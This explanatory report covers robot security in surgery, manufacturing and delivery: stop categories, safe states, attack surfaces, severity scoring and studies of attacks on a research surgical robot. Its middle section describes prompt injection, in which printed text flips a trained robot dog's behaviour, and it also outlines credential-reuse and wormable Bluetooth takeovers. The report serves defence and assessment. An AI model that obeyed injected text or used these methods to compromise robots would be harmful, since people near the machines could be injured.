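# Security of Robots in Surgery, Manufacturing and Delivery, and the Cost of Stopping or Changing Them

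## Robots in critical roles and what it means to stop them

Robots are machines that move physical things under the control of a computer. Hospitals use them to hold instruments inside patients, factories use them to weld and lift, and delivery companies use them to fly parcels to houses. Many depend on a network or radio link, which outsiders could use to break in. Robot security means keeping outsiders from taking control of a robot or disabling it. It overlaps with the question of how to stop robots, because operators usually respond to a misbehaving robot by stopping it, and stopping it at the wrong moment can itself injure someone.

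### Three machines and the people near them

In a robotic operation, the surgeon sits at a console away from the table and watches a three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient. The surgeon's hand movements control forceps or scissors at the ends of three or four jointed arms, which reach into the body through small incisions. Intuitive's *About da Vinci Systems* describes a third unit in the widely used da Vinci system, the vision cart, which links the console to the arms. An assistant and a scrub nurse work at the bedside, within reach of the arms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, argues in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that the device is not really a robot because it cannot operate without direct human control. This distinction matters less for security than it may seem, because the surgeon controls the instruments only through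 software. *Standardising robotic system setup* (Shakir, Lingam and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of robotic procedures worldwide in 2023 at more than 2.25 million.

In normal production, a factory arm repeats a stored program without human guidance, such as welding a car body or stacking boxes. An industrial controller runs the program and coordinates the arm with conveyors and other machines. A fence keeps most people out. *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), describes setters who program the arm from inside the fence, holding an enabling switch while the arm normally moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. Other workers load parts through openings. Collaborative robots often work without a fence and limit their own force instead.

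A delivery drone carries a parcel along a planned route while an operator, perhaps many kilometres away, supervises it over a radio link. The people closest to it are usually residents and passers-by underneath. They have no stop button, and most of them don't know who operates it.

### The chain from command to motor

The three machines have the same chain of control. A surgeon, a production program or route-planning software determines what the robot should do. A network carries the instruction to the main controller, which works out how each joint or rotor must move. The motors carry out the movement, and sensors send the result back up the chain.

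A safety controller often sits between the main controller and the motors. It is a separate, simpler computer that enforces limits and can stop the robot regardless of what the main controller commands. Factories need one because, according to DGUV, the program that runs production does not normally meet the requirements for protecting people. Makers of factory arms therefore add a protection system with two channels that check each other. Such a system can monitor joint positions, speed, force, momentum and the distance the arm needs to stop, according to the *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of collaborative arms. Refineries and chemical plants use a larger system of this kind, called a safety instrumented system. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute, describes it as a set of sensors, logic and actuators (often valves)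 that brings a process to a safe state when it crosses a threshold. A small drone may lack a separate safety controller and rely on emergency routines in its flight computer.

Remote compromise means that an unauthorised person gains control of a robot's commands, settings or data through a network or radio link. It can begin at any of these links, and what the intruder can do depends on which one they reach. In May 2026 Universal Robots warned of a flaw that let an attacker on the same network run commands on the arm's operating system without logging in. Hannover Messe's *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026) reports that the flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and that a software update fixes it. A safety controller gives some protection if an attacker exploits such a flaw, but only against breaches of the limits it checks, so an arm can still weld the wrong seam while staying within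 its permitted speed and force.

### Safety and security

Safety traditionally means protection from accidents, and security means protection from intentional harm. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes this distinction and adds a second, in which safety concerns what the robot may do to its surroundings and security concerns what the surroundings may do to the robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, also treats safety as a matter of unacceptable physical risk and security as a matter of deliberate compromise.

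Safety and security often coincide. An unauthorised person who can change a robot's speed limit can defeat a safety measure, and IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) treats security threats as a possible reason for a machine to become unsafe. The 2011 edition of the standard for industrial robots had no cybersecurity requirements. The 2025 edition, as Universal Robots summarises it, requires manufacturers to assess security and to add protection wherever a cyber threat could create a safety risk.

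Security and safety can also conflict. For example, an operator's screen might lock after a few idle minutes, a sensible precaution against strangers. If a pallet then slips and the arm begins to crush it against the conveyor, the operator has to type a password before the screen will accept a command to halt, and the delay makes the accident worse. NIST says that an office network may restrict access as tightly as security requires, but that strict access control on industrial equipment should not hamper the people who operate it, and that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

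That rule is hard to apply because safety and security measures can undermine each other. A stop button that anyone can reach improves safety, but a saboteur can also use it. Cutting a suspect drone off from the network shuts out the legitimate operator along with the intruder. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) argues that reducing exposure to attack does not necessarily reduce overall risk, because restrictions have physical consequences of their own. It proposes a range of modes between full operation and complete isolation, such as one that lets operators read data from the machine but command only a limited set of movements.

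### Kinds of stop

Engineers classify stops by what triggers them and by what happens to the power.

A person triggers an emergency stop by hand to avert danger, for example by pressing the red button on an escalator when a child's shoe is caught in the steps. The safety system triggers a protective stop automatically when a limit is crossed, as when lift doors halt because a hand has broken their light beam. Factories use the same principle in the light curtain, a row of beams across an opening in the fence.

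The stop categories describe the power, and they come from an electrical standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1:

- **Category 0** cuts power at once. Pulling the plug on a desk fan is a category 0 stop, and the blades go on turning for a while. On a robot arm every joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* notes.
- **Category 1** brakes under control and then cuts power, like a driver who pulls over and switches off the engine. The arm keeps to its path until it stands still.
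- **Category 2** brakes under control and keeps the power on, like a driver waiting at a red light with the engine running. The arm holds its position and can resume quickly.

Universal Robots' arms use a category 1 stop for the emergency button, category 2 when a light curtain triggers the stop, and category 0 or 1 when the arm exceeds a limit or develops a fault. Other makers can choose differently within limits. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to Elektor's *Functional Safety and its Application to Automated Industrial Cobots*, and DGUV accepts category 2 for a protective stop only if the safety system keeps checking that the arm is stationary.

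Category 0 may not always be the most cautious choice, even on an ordinary factory arm. According to DGUV, braking hard with the mechanical brakes wears them out, which makes the next stop less reliable. Category 1 spares the brakes but relies on the drive electronics. If these fail during the stop, the arm may keep moving or even speed up, which DGUV considers unlikely but possible. Both kinds of stop also take time, because the signal has to pass through the controls before the arm starts to brake. The braking distance then depends on the load, the speed and how far the arm is extended.

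These categories belong to factory machinery, but surgical robots have close equivalents. The da Vinci console has an emergency button, which *Expert consensus on robotic surgery for colorectal cancer (2015 edition)* tells staff not to use except in an emergency. Hugo, a competing system made by Medtronic, has something very like a protective stop. *Early clinical evaluation of the Hugo robotic-assisted surgery (RAS)* reports that frequent alarms early in the series froze the instruments until the surgeon tapped the console to acknowledge the error. The alarms often went off just because two arms were close together or touching lightly.

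### Why "off" is not always safe

Every stop is supposed to bring a robot to a safe state, the condition in which it does the least harm at that moment. Classical machine safety assumes this means having the power off, which Ding, Cui and colleagues call the "fail-passive" assumption in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). The assumption suits a machine bolted to the floor, which brakes or coasts to a standstill and stays there.

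Cutting a robot's power is less likely to be safe when the robot is holding something. A vacuum or electromagnetic gripper drops its load when its supply fails. Gravity can also move the robot itself. A motor without power coasts, as Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains, and outside forces then influence how it comes to rest. A heavy vertical axis with no brake would sink.

In surgery, the robot's instrument may be what protects the patient. If a robotic arm is pressing on a bleeding vessel, withdrawing it restarts the bleeding, and Shakir and colleagues warn the assistant against removing that instrument during an emergency. If an instrument has frozen shut on tissue, however, staff need to release it, and they use a small hexagonal key to open its jaws by hand. Cutting the power does not give staff clear access to the patient, because the cart that carries the arms cannot be moved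 away while any arm is still attached.

The danger of stopping a robot is clearest with a drone in the air. A multi-rotor drone that loses power falls, along with its parcel. Hovering is safer, but only while the battery lasts, and landing is safer still if the ground below is clear.

Machines that must keep working to be safe pose a further difficulty, and the best evidence on it comes from legged robots. Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a conventional safety system around a two-legged robot in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain, an emergency button, a safety controller and a wireless link. Established methods could assess this system up to the point where it sent the stop command to the robot, but not what happened next, because a walking robot falls over without power and needs its balancing software to stand still safely. The study tests feasibility and does not claim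 certification for the whole system. Its reasoning also applies to drones, since hovering depends on working software too. If an attacker has reached the main controller, these gentler safe states may therefore be unavailable, although cutting power works even when the software is corrupt.

The safe state also changes with the task. An empty gripper can lose power, while a loaded one should first put down its load. A surgical camera that is only being used to look can freeze in place with little consequence, but a clamp on an artery should keep its grip. Designers therefore replace a full stop with reduced modes called fallbacks, such as holding position, slowing down, landing, or handing over to a person.

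### Four outcomes

When somebody considers stopping a robot, it matters whether an outsider has gained control of it and whether it keeps running. Here, a robot is sound if no unauthorised person controls its commands, settings or data. A sound robot can still break down or obey a mistaken order. A robot may be sound or not, and running or stopped, which gives four outcomes, each with its own harm.

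| Outcome | Surgical robot | Factory arm | Delivery drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound robot runs | Injury from a broken part or a surgeon's error | A worker crushed after stepping into the cell | Injury or damage after a mechanical failure |
| A sound robot is stopped | A longer operation, or a change of method with the patient already open | Lost output, spoiled parts, a dropped load | A late parcel, or a descent onto whatever is below |
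| A compromised robot runs | Instruments that no longer follow the surgeon's hands | A blow to a worker, or hidden defects in the product | A crash the attacker has chosen, or theft |
| A compromised robot is stopped | The dangers of any stop, on top of damage already done | A halted line, with faulty parts perhaps already shipped | A descent at a place the attacker may have picked |

Some harm occurs even in the baseline case, shown in the first row. According to DGUV, Germany recorded between 138 and 377 notifiable accidents a year on robots and similar automatic handling machines from 2005 to 2012, and between 3 and 15 serious ones, while the number of installed robot systems grew from 126,000 to almost 162,000. The accident figures are old, and they include falls and deliberately bypassed guards as well as technical failures. For surgery, *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* cites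 malfunction rates between 0.4% and 4.6%. Most malfunction reports involve no injury, and the FDA cautions that a report alone seldom establishes whether the device caused the event.

Stopping a robot that is working correctly is sometimes right, for instance when a colleague has walked into the cell, but at other times it has no benefit. A spurious stop is one triggered even though the robot was working correctly. A forced shutdown comes from outside, against the operator's wishes, and may be caused by an attacker, a supplier or an authority. An attacker can cause one through denial of service, which makes a system unavailable without taking control of it, so an attacker may be able to do harm without ever commanding the robot.

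A surgical robot can also stop without an attack. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, a nurse at a Brazilian hospital recalls a power failure in the middle of an operation. The nurse undocked the robot, removing its instruments and arms from the patient so that staff could reach the body. The system had restarted by then, but it might have been unstable, so the surgeon chose conversion, finishing the operation by hand, in this case through open surgery. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a study of 14 years of FDA reports, counts an interrupted or prolonged procedure as an effect on the patient, alongside injury.

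A compromised robot that keeps running can do the most obvious damage, but it may look no different from a sound one. If an attacker shifts a weld by a few millimetres, the arm still moves smoothly. The person at the stop button therefore often has to act without knowing which row of the table applies, so any rule for stopping must weigh the possible mistakes against each other. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* warns against using a single trust score, because a low score can mean either signs of an attack or too little information.

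Stopping a compromised robot can prevent the attacker from moving it further, but it does not undo what has already happened. It also carries the same dangers as any other stop, and the attacker may be able to choose when it happens. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes how a four-legged robot on a staircase can tumble if its motors shut down when an attack is detected. The survey cites an experiment in which impact speeds were about three times as high in uncontrolled falls as in a controlled descent. There may be less than a second between detection and physical consequence, which is too short for an operator to work out a safe way down, so the robot's designers have to provide one in advance.

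## Assessing who can reach a robot and what they could make it do

Before a team can plan how to stop a robot safely, it has to know what an intruder could do with it. To find out, an assessor lists every way into the robot, establishes what an intruder could change through each one, traces each change to the physical harm it could cause, and ranks the results. Published research on robot flaws mostly covers the first two steps. The harm depends on where the robot works and who is next to it, so the hospital or factory has to do the last two steps itself.

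### Listing the ways in

Most robots have some or all of these six:

| Way in | Where the intruder has to be | What they could typically change |
|---|---|---|
| Radio, such as Bluetooth or the robot's own Wi-Fi | Within radio range | Settings, and often movement commands |
| Local network | On the site's network, perhaps through an infected office computer | Commands, programs, operators' screens |
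| Supplier's cloud | Anywhere | Commands and data for every robot connected to it |
| Maintenance access | Anywhere, with a technician's login | Almost everything, sometimes including safety limits |
| Update channel | Anywhere, or between the robot and the update server | The robot's software itself |
| Physical port | At the robot | Often everything, but on one robot at a time |

A robot's manual is a poor guide to its connections, because some robots have connections that their owners don't know about. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) report finding a mobile-phone modem inside a Hookii robot lawnmower, which gave it a link to the internet separate from the owner's Wi-Fi. They found no documented way to turn the modem off. In *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) report that the G1, a humanoid robot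 from the Chinese company Unitree, sent sensor data continuously to outside servers and reconnected by itself when the link dropped. They also warn that an intruder who controls the robot could use it to attack other computers on the site, even on a network with no internet connection. An assessor should therefore monitor what the robot sends and receives, and look inside the case.

The conditions each attack requires also belong on the list. For example, an intruder can exploit the Universal Robots flaw described earlier only if the arm is running a particular service and the intruder can reach it over the network, as TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* explains.

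### Following a change to the harm

An intruder may be able to change a robot's commands, settings or sensor data, alter what the operator sees on screen, or make the robot unavailable. A single flaw can allow several of these. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could open the administration page without a login, then watch through the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensors and trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw let an intruder on the local network lock out the operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity agency that published the flaws, knew of no fix.

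To judge what harm a change could cause, the assessor has to ask what would move and what would still protect the people nearby. The HOBOT S7 Pro is a window-cleaning robot that holds itself to the glass by suction. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that it accepted Bluetooth commands, including motor commands, from any device in range, and concluded that an intruder could switch off the suction while the robot was on a window. That command would only stop a motor, but it could drop the robot onto somebody's head, though it would do almost no harm on a ground-floor window.

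The harm may also depend on what the robot is carrying. *PhantomTac Attack Tricks Robots Into Dropping or Crushing Objects* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on an attack that would matter far more if the robot were holding a blood sample than if it were holding a towel.

Some of these attack chains include a step that nobody has tested. The Hypershell X is an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk. Anyone in Bluetooth range could send it 177 different commands, some of them for the motors. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also read the app's code and found an error that might reverse a motor setting, but they didn't confirm it with a working attack. An assessor should record the error as something to test, not as a proven way to make the wearer fall.

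### Looking up known flaws

An assessor can also check whether anyone has reported flaws in the robot. The usual place to start is the CVE list, which gives publicly disclosed flaws a standard number. According to the forum post *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, each entry has a short description and references, but no information on the flaw's impact or how to fix it. The post announced a separate database for robots, run by the Spanish security company Alias Robotics. The accompanying paper, *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019), reports no other known database with more than a few dozen robot entries.

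A larger one, open to the public, appeared on 2 December 2026. It covers known flaws in robots and drones and in the AI software that runs them, and its publisher is the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to DEF CON, a conference for hackers. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the results of the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

- The group assessed 1,134 records. An intruder could exploit 897 of them (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. The other 229 presumably require an intruder who already has some access to the software.
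- Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) were open to attack over a network with no login and no action by the user.
- The group could confirm a fix for 127 of those 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software.
- It judged that 81 of the robot records (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety, but stresses that this is its own analysis and not a count of proven attacks.

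These are shares of reported flaws, not of robots in use. Researchers probably look hardest for flaws they can exploit from a distance, which would raise the first two figures. A flaw without a confirmed fix may also have one that the supplier never announced. The security company VicOne helped to build the database and has a commercial interest in the subject, though that doesn't make the counts wrong. CTFtime, a website that lists hacking competitions, names researchers from VicOne's laboratory as the organisers of the Robotic Hacking Village.

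A robot with no CVE record isn't necessarily secure. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found 38 flaws in the mower, the exoskeleton and the window cleaner, but chose not to request CVE numbers for any of them because they think the system does little to get flaws fixed. Hypershell told them it was not accepting security reports from outside. It is useful to ask whether a supplier accepts such reports before buying from it.

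### How one flaw reaches many robots

Credentials are the passwords, keys and certificates that a machine uses to prove its identity. An intruder who extracts them from one robot may be able to get into the whole fleet if the supplier puts the same ones in every robot. Giving each robot its own credentials should limit the intruder to that one robot.

Researchers took control of a single Hookii mower through a service that required no login. On it they found the password for the supplier's message server, which passes commands and data between the company and its mowers. Every mower in the fleet used the same password. The server's administrator account still had its default password. With both passwords, the researchers could see 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

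Giving each robot its own credentials helps only if the server also limits what those credentials allow. Every Shark robot vacuum had its own certificate, but the permissions were so broad that a certificate from one vacuum could command others in the same cloud region. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a researcher confirmed this on two vacuums he had bought. He also saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers on the network in a day, about 674,000 of them with the kind of reply linked to the command feature. Nobody took over that many machines, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. Flaws in a supplier's cloud can affect the most robots, but they may also be the quickest to fix because owners don't have to install anything. The maker closed this one in July 2026 by changing its cloud.

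An attack can also spread from robot to robot. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme described how to take full control of a Unitree G1 EDU from Bluetooth range, without pairing or a password. This was possible partly because Unitree's cloud gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. A compromised G1 could then use its own radio to attack the next one in range, making the attack "wormable". Keeping the robots off the internet would not stop this last step, because they only need to come within radio range of each other.

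Laflamme tested the spread on two robots in one room, so it is unclear how far it would get in a real building. Unitree corrected its cloud in July and released new software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it. In August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) had also described the fixed versions as unverified. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported an earlier Bluetooth flaw, disclosed in September 2025, that affected two of the company's four-legged robots and two of its humanoids. Its discoverers called that flaw wormable too.

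Suppliers connect professional robots in similar ways to these machines, and professional robots have had the same weaknesses. In 2020 Alias Robotics reported a fixed wireless password in transport robots from the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR). GCVE (2020), a European catalogue of flaws, lists the flaw with a severity score of 9.8. The robots' control page also had a default login, printed in old user guides, which according to GCVE put a remote takeover within reach of "entry-level attackers". The physical harm doesn't carry over, because none of these machines operates on patients, works on a production line or delivers parcels. The percentages don't either, since a surgical robot has different motors, different safeguards and trained staff beside it.

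Another record from Alias Robotics lists the same insecure defaults for several MiR models and four models sold under the name ER. An operator should therefore ask whose platform a robot is built on and search for flaws under that name as well. A flaw that affects every unit may force the operator to withdraw them all at once, and Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* recommends planning for this.

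### Robots that take instructions from an AI model

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, an AI system that turns camera images and words into movements. An attacker may also be able to change what these robots do just by showing them text. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

VicOne showed at a security conference in Taiwan that printed text could change a robot dog's behavior, the Taiwanese outlet iThome reported in June 2026. The company had trained the dog to take up a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. A researcher then laid a conference flyer with phrases in large bold type about combat posture and detecting hostility over the picture of the woman. When the dog's camera picked up the text, the dog switched from the heart to raised fists.

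The demonstration makes it plausible that printed text can override what a robot was trained to do. It provides little evidence of how often this would work elsewhere, because VicOne trained the robot, designed the flyer and chose the moment, and iThome's account gives no success rate. VicOne then prepared a competition for the 2026 DEF CON conference, in which teams attack simulated copies of two small robots, Reachy Mini Lite and LeKiwi. VicOne says the tasks include manipulated instructions, tampered models and misleading images. The announcement came before the event, so it contains no results.

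If a robot interprets text or speech, the assessor should add its cameras and microphones to the list of ways an attacker could reach it. This doesn't apply to a factory arm that repeats a stored program or a surgical robot that only follows the surgeon's hands. The remedy is to keep the safety limits outside the AI model, in a safety controller that doesn't act on written or spoken instructions.

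### How much skill and time an attacker needs

Robots used to have some protection from being unusual, because an attacker had to learn how they worked. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI has largely removed this protection. They gave CAI, an AI agent for security testing, only the names of the three consumer robots. CAI searched for ways in, tested them and helped build working attacks. With its help, the researchers found the 38 flaws in about seven hours in total, and they rated 30 of these high or critical in severity. They estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours, and conclude that anyone with current AI tools could do such work.

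This conclusion goes further than the evidence. A human operator guided the agent throughout, and the authors include experienced robot hackers, so the study does not show how a beginner would have done. The times are approximate and, as the authors acknowledge, not controlled measurements. The 33 hours are an estimate, and the one real comparison is less dramatic. In a human-led assessment of the exoskeleton, a separate team got similar results in about five hours. Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI.

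These robots were also easy targets, because all three accepted some commands or connections without a login. IOActive (2026), a security company that employs one of the authors, says it found the same kinds of weakness in robots in 2017. Some of the speed may therefore be due to the robots' weak security more than the AI's ability, and a well-protected machine might take much longer.

Tools for finding software bugs are improving. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December 2026 the AI company Anthropic said its Claude models had found 11 of 21 known past software bugs when simply pointed at the code. An assessor therefore shouldn't rate a weakness as minor just because exploiting it seems to require rare knowledge.

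### What a severity score measures

Once the assessor has a list of weaknesses, it is tempting to rank them by their published scores. The most common is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The base score in version 3.1 adds two parts. For a flaw whose effects stay within the affected system, they are:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

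The first part measures how easy the attack is, based on where the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what access rights it requires (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). The second part measures the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), meaning whether the attacker can read data, alter it or make the system unavailable. Each counts as 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The sum of the two parts is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

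An easy attack over a network that needs no login and no user action has an exploitability score of 3.89. If it also causes a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, its impact score is 5.87 and its overall score is 9.8. If the attacker has to be nearby, the overall score drops to 8.8.

The formula has no term for people or objects. For example, a robot could have three network flaws that are easy to exploit without a login. One lets an intruder copy its map, another lets them raise its speed limit, and the third lets them freeze it in a doorway. Each causes a high loss of just one kind, so each has an impact of 3.60 and a score of 7.5. The scores would be the same whether the robot weighed 3 kilograms or 300.

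Version 4.0 of CVSS allows an assessor to record effects on human safety, but its base score still leaves them out. Alias Robotics has proposed a Robot Vulnerability Scoring System that accounts for safety and a flaw's downstream implications. That corrects the most obvious omission, although no score attached to a product can reflect who is near a particular robot. CVSS remains useful for judging how easy an attack is, but the assessor has to judge separately what harm it could cause.

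### An example: a hospital transport robot

In this invented example, a hospital has twelve self-driving carts that carry medicines, blood and meals. They call lifts and open doors through the hospital network. A laser scanner near the floor, connected to a safety controller, makes a cart brake when someone is in its path. Nurses enter jobs on a tablet, the supplier monitors the carts through its cloud, and technicians plug a laptop into a port behind a panel. The assessor finds five weaknesses, scored with the formula above.

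| Rank | Weakness | What an intruder could do | Possible harm | CVSS | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All carts share one key for the supplier's cloud | Pause all twelve from anywhere | Blood arrives late; a cart blocks the way of a patient's bed | 7.5 | A separate key for each cart |
| 2 | All technicians share one password for the port | Shrink the zone in which the cart brakes for people | A cart knocks down a frail patient | 4.3 | Personal logins; a check of the zone after every service |
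| 3 | Any tablet login can edit any job | Send medicines to the wrong ward and mark them as delivered | A missed or wrong dose | 6.5 | Logins limited to one ward; a label check on arrival |
| 4 | The carts' own Wi-Fi has a default password | Drive one cart from the corridor | Minor collisions and spilled loads, since the scanner still works | 8.8 | A new password, or no Wi-Fi |
| 5 | Visitors' Wi-Fi gives access to the map and delivery log | Learn where the carts go and when | None directly, though it could help a thief | 7.5 | A separate network for visitors |

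The assessor ranks the weaknesses by how badly someone could be hurt, then by how many carts an intruder could affect at once and how easy the attack is. CVSS alone would put the Wi-Fi password first and the service port last. The port scores low because an intruder has to stand at the cart and know the password, but it is the only weakness on the list that lets an intruder disable the protection against running into people.

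The ranking holds only if the weaknesses can't be combined, so the assessor should try to combine them. The most important question for the supplier is whether the braking zone can also be changed over the cart's Wi-Fi. If it can, someone in the corridor could shrink the zone and then drive the cart into a patient, and the Wi-Fi password would become the top-ranked weakness. The assessor can test this on an empty cart in a closed room. The ranking also depends on what the carts carry. If they delivered only clean sheets, pausing the whole fleet would still block corridors but would not delay blood for a patient.

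## How an attack on a surgical robot could harm a patient

An attacker can interfere with a robotic operation through the link that carries the surgeon's commands to the robot, the software inside the robot, or the hospital and supplier systems around it. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on the link and on the software, but only in laboratories. Attacks on the surrounding systems have delayed real operations, without anyone taking control of a robot.

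### The link between surgeon and robot

The best-known experiments on the link come from the University of Washington. *To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci, Herron and colleagues, 2015) describes attacks on the Raven II, a two-armed robot that receives its commands over an ordinary computer network. Twenty engineering and computer science students used the robot to move three rubber blocks from one side of a pegboard to the other, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons, while the researchers interfered from another computer on the same network.

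The researchers distinguish three classes of attack by how they affect the surgeon's intentions. In intention modification, the attacker changes the surgeon's commands on their way to the robot. In intention manipulation, the attacker leaves the commands unchanged but falsifies the images or touch feedback the surgeon receives, so a surgeon who does everything right may still cut in the wrong place. In hijacking, the attacker takes control of the robot, and the surgeon's commands have no effect.

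Some of the modification attacks required no understanding of the commands. When the researchers randomly discarded 55% of the messages, the robot still worked but participants had trouble gripping the blocks, and at 90% it was almost unusable. Random delays of up to 0.7 seconds increased the time three participants needed for the task from between 33 and 65 seconds to between 72 and 745 seconds. The effect varied widely. Under one type of delay, one participant finished in 87 seconds and another took 555.

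The researchers also changed the content of the commands, and five participants rated how hard this made the task. Four noticed the attack and one apparently didn't, but all five finished. They adapted within about a second and a half even when the attack completely inverted the arms' movements. The grippers were more sensitive, because changing a single open or close command had a profound effect on the task. Dropping a rubber block does no harm, but a clamp that opened on an artery could cause serious bleeding.

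Bonaci and colleagues did not test falsified feedback separately. They expect it to be harder to notice, but also harder to carry out, because the attacker has to alter a large amount of video.

In the hijacking tests, the researchers took over the robot completely because it accepted correctly formed commands from any sender. Its protective stop also made denial of service easy. The Raven II halts automatically when a command would move an arm too fast or outside its permitted area, which protects the patient from violent movement. But a single false command of this kind stopped the robot, and repeating the command kept it from restarting properly. During an operation, the team would probably have to undock the robot and convert to surgery without it.

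These results show what an attacker could do to the Raven II, but they are weaker evidence of how a surgeon would cope, because the students knew that an attack might come. A surgeon who didn't expect one might take longer than a second and a half to understand what was happening, and an error lasting that long is more serious during surgery than in a pegboard exercise.

Encryption and authentication can prevent many of these attacks with little extra computing. Encryption makes messages unreadable to outsiders, and authentication lets the robot check who sent a command and reject commands from unauthorized senders. Bonaci and colleagues tested encryption on a separate computer between the console and the robot. It took about 3,000 kilobytes of extra memory, and they saw no noticeable increase in processor load. They doubted that a robot could encrypt its video fast enough, so they proposed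 authenticating every message as a minimum. Neither measure stops an attacker who delays or discards messages, or floods the link with useless ones.

The doubt about video now looks out of date. In *Impact of data compression and security devices on telesurgery systems*, Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2025) tested the hinotori, a commercial Japanese robot, with the surgeon and robot in hospitals about 30 kilometres apart. Encrypting the connection changed the bandwidth by about 5 megabits per second and did not increase the delay.

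The Raven II is a research platform that the FDA has not approved for use on patients. When the experiments came out, the University of Washington said that surgeons normally use approved robots in the same room as the patient, over a hardwired connection. These robots typically don't rely on public networks, so the attacks would be much harder to carry out.

Telesurgery, in which the surgeon operates from another site, removes some of that protection. In March 2026 a surgeon in London used a commercial robot called Toumai to remove a cancerous prostate from a patient in Gibraltar, according to Fox News' *Remote robot surgery removes cancer 1,500 miles away*. A surgeon in Florida has since done a similar operation from about 35 miles away, in a study that the FDA permitted without approving the system for general use. UA.News' *Хірург у Флориді видалив простату пацієнтові за 35 миль*, citing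 The Guardian, adds that the same study had already included ten operations between Orlando and Luanda, in Angola. In both London and Florida, surgeons stood by at the patient's side.

### The robot's own software

Encrypting the link does not help if the attacker has already compromised the robot. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied this case in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, also on a Raven II. They assumed that the attacker had broken into the hospital network and installed malicious software on the robot's control computer. The software waited until someone was operating, then changed commands that had already passed the robot's safety checks. The changed commands still had a valid format, so a format check would not have caught them. The attack could make an arm jump by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, or halt the robot mid-operation.

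The researchers' remedy is to predict what a command would do before the motors carry it out. Their detector contains a mathematical model of the arm. For each command, it works out how strongly the motors would accelerate the arm, and then calculates the arm's position and speed one step later. With the simpler of the two methods they tried, the calculation is:

Next position = current position + current speed × time step

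Next speed = current speed + acceleration × time step

The time step is one millisecond. The detector is meant to catch any command that would make the instrument tip jump by more than 1 millimetre within one or two milliseconds, a limit based on surgeons' advice. It can then hold the arm in an earlier safe position or stop the robot.

To keep false alarms down, the researchers first measured the speeds that occur in 600 normal runs of the model. The detector raises an alarm only if the motor's speed, the motor's acceleration and the joint's speed are all abnormal. The calculation takes 0.011 milliseconds on average, well within the one millisecond between the robot's commands. It is this fast partly because the detector models only three of the arm's seven joints, the ones that contribute most to the position of the tip.

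The researchers compared the detector with the Raven II's existing safety checks in two types of attack:

| Attack | Method | Accuracy | Harmful cases caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False surgeon commands | Detector | 88.0% | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| False surgeon commands | Existing checks | 84.6% | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Altered motor commands | Detector | 92.0% | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| Altered motor commands | Existing checks | 90.7% | 81.0% | 4.6% |

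The accuracy figures understate the difference between the two methods. The detector catches many more of the harmful cases, but it also raises more false alarms. If every alarm halts the robot, each false alarm stops it unnecessarily, so whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms depends on how harmful a stop would be at that moment.

Most of the 3,286 runs behind these figures were simulations, although the researchers repeated representative attacks on the real robot. The detector detects only sudden jumps, so it would presumably miss an attack that moved an instrument slowly and smoothly into the wrong tissue. Malicious software on the same computer might also be able to switch it off. Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore recommend placing the detector as close to the motors as possible, on separate hardware that is harder for an attacker to reach, like the safety controller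 in a factory.

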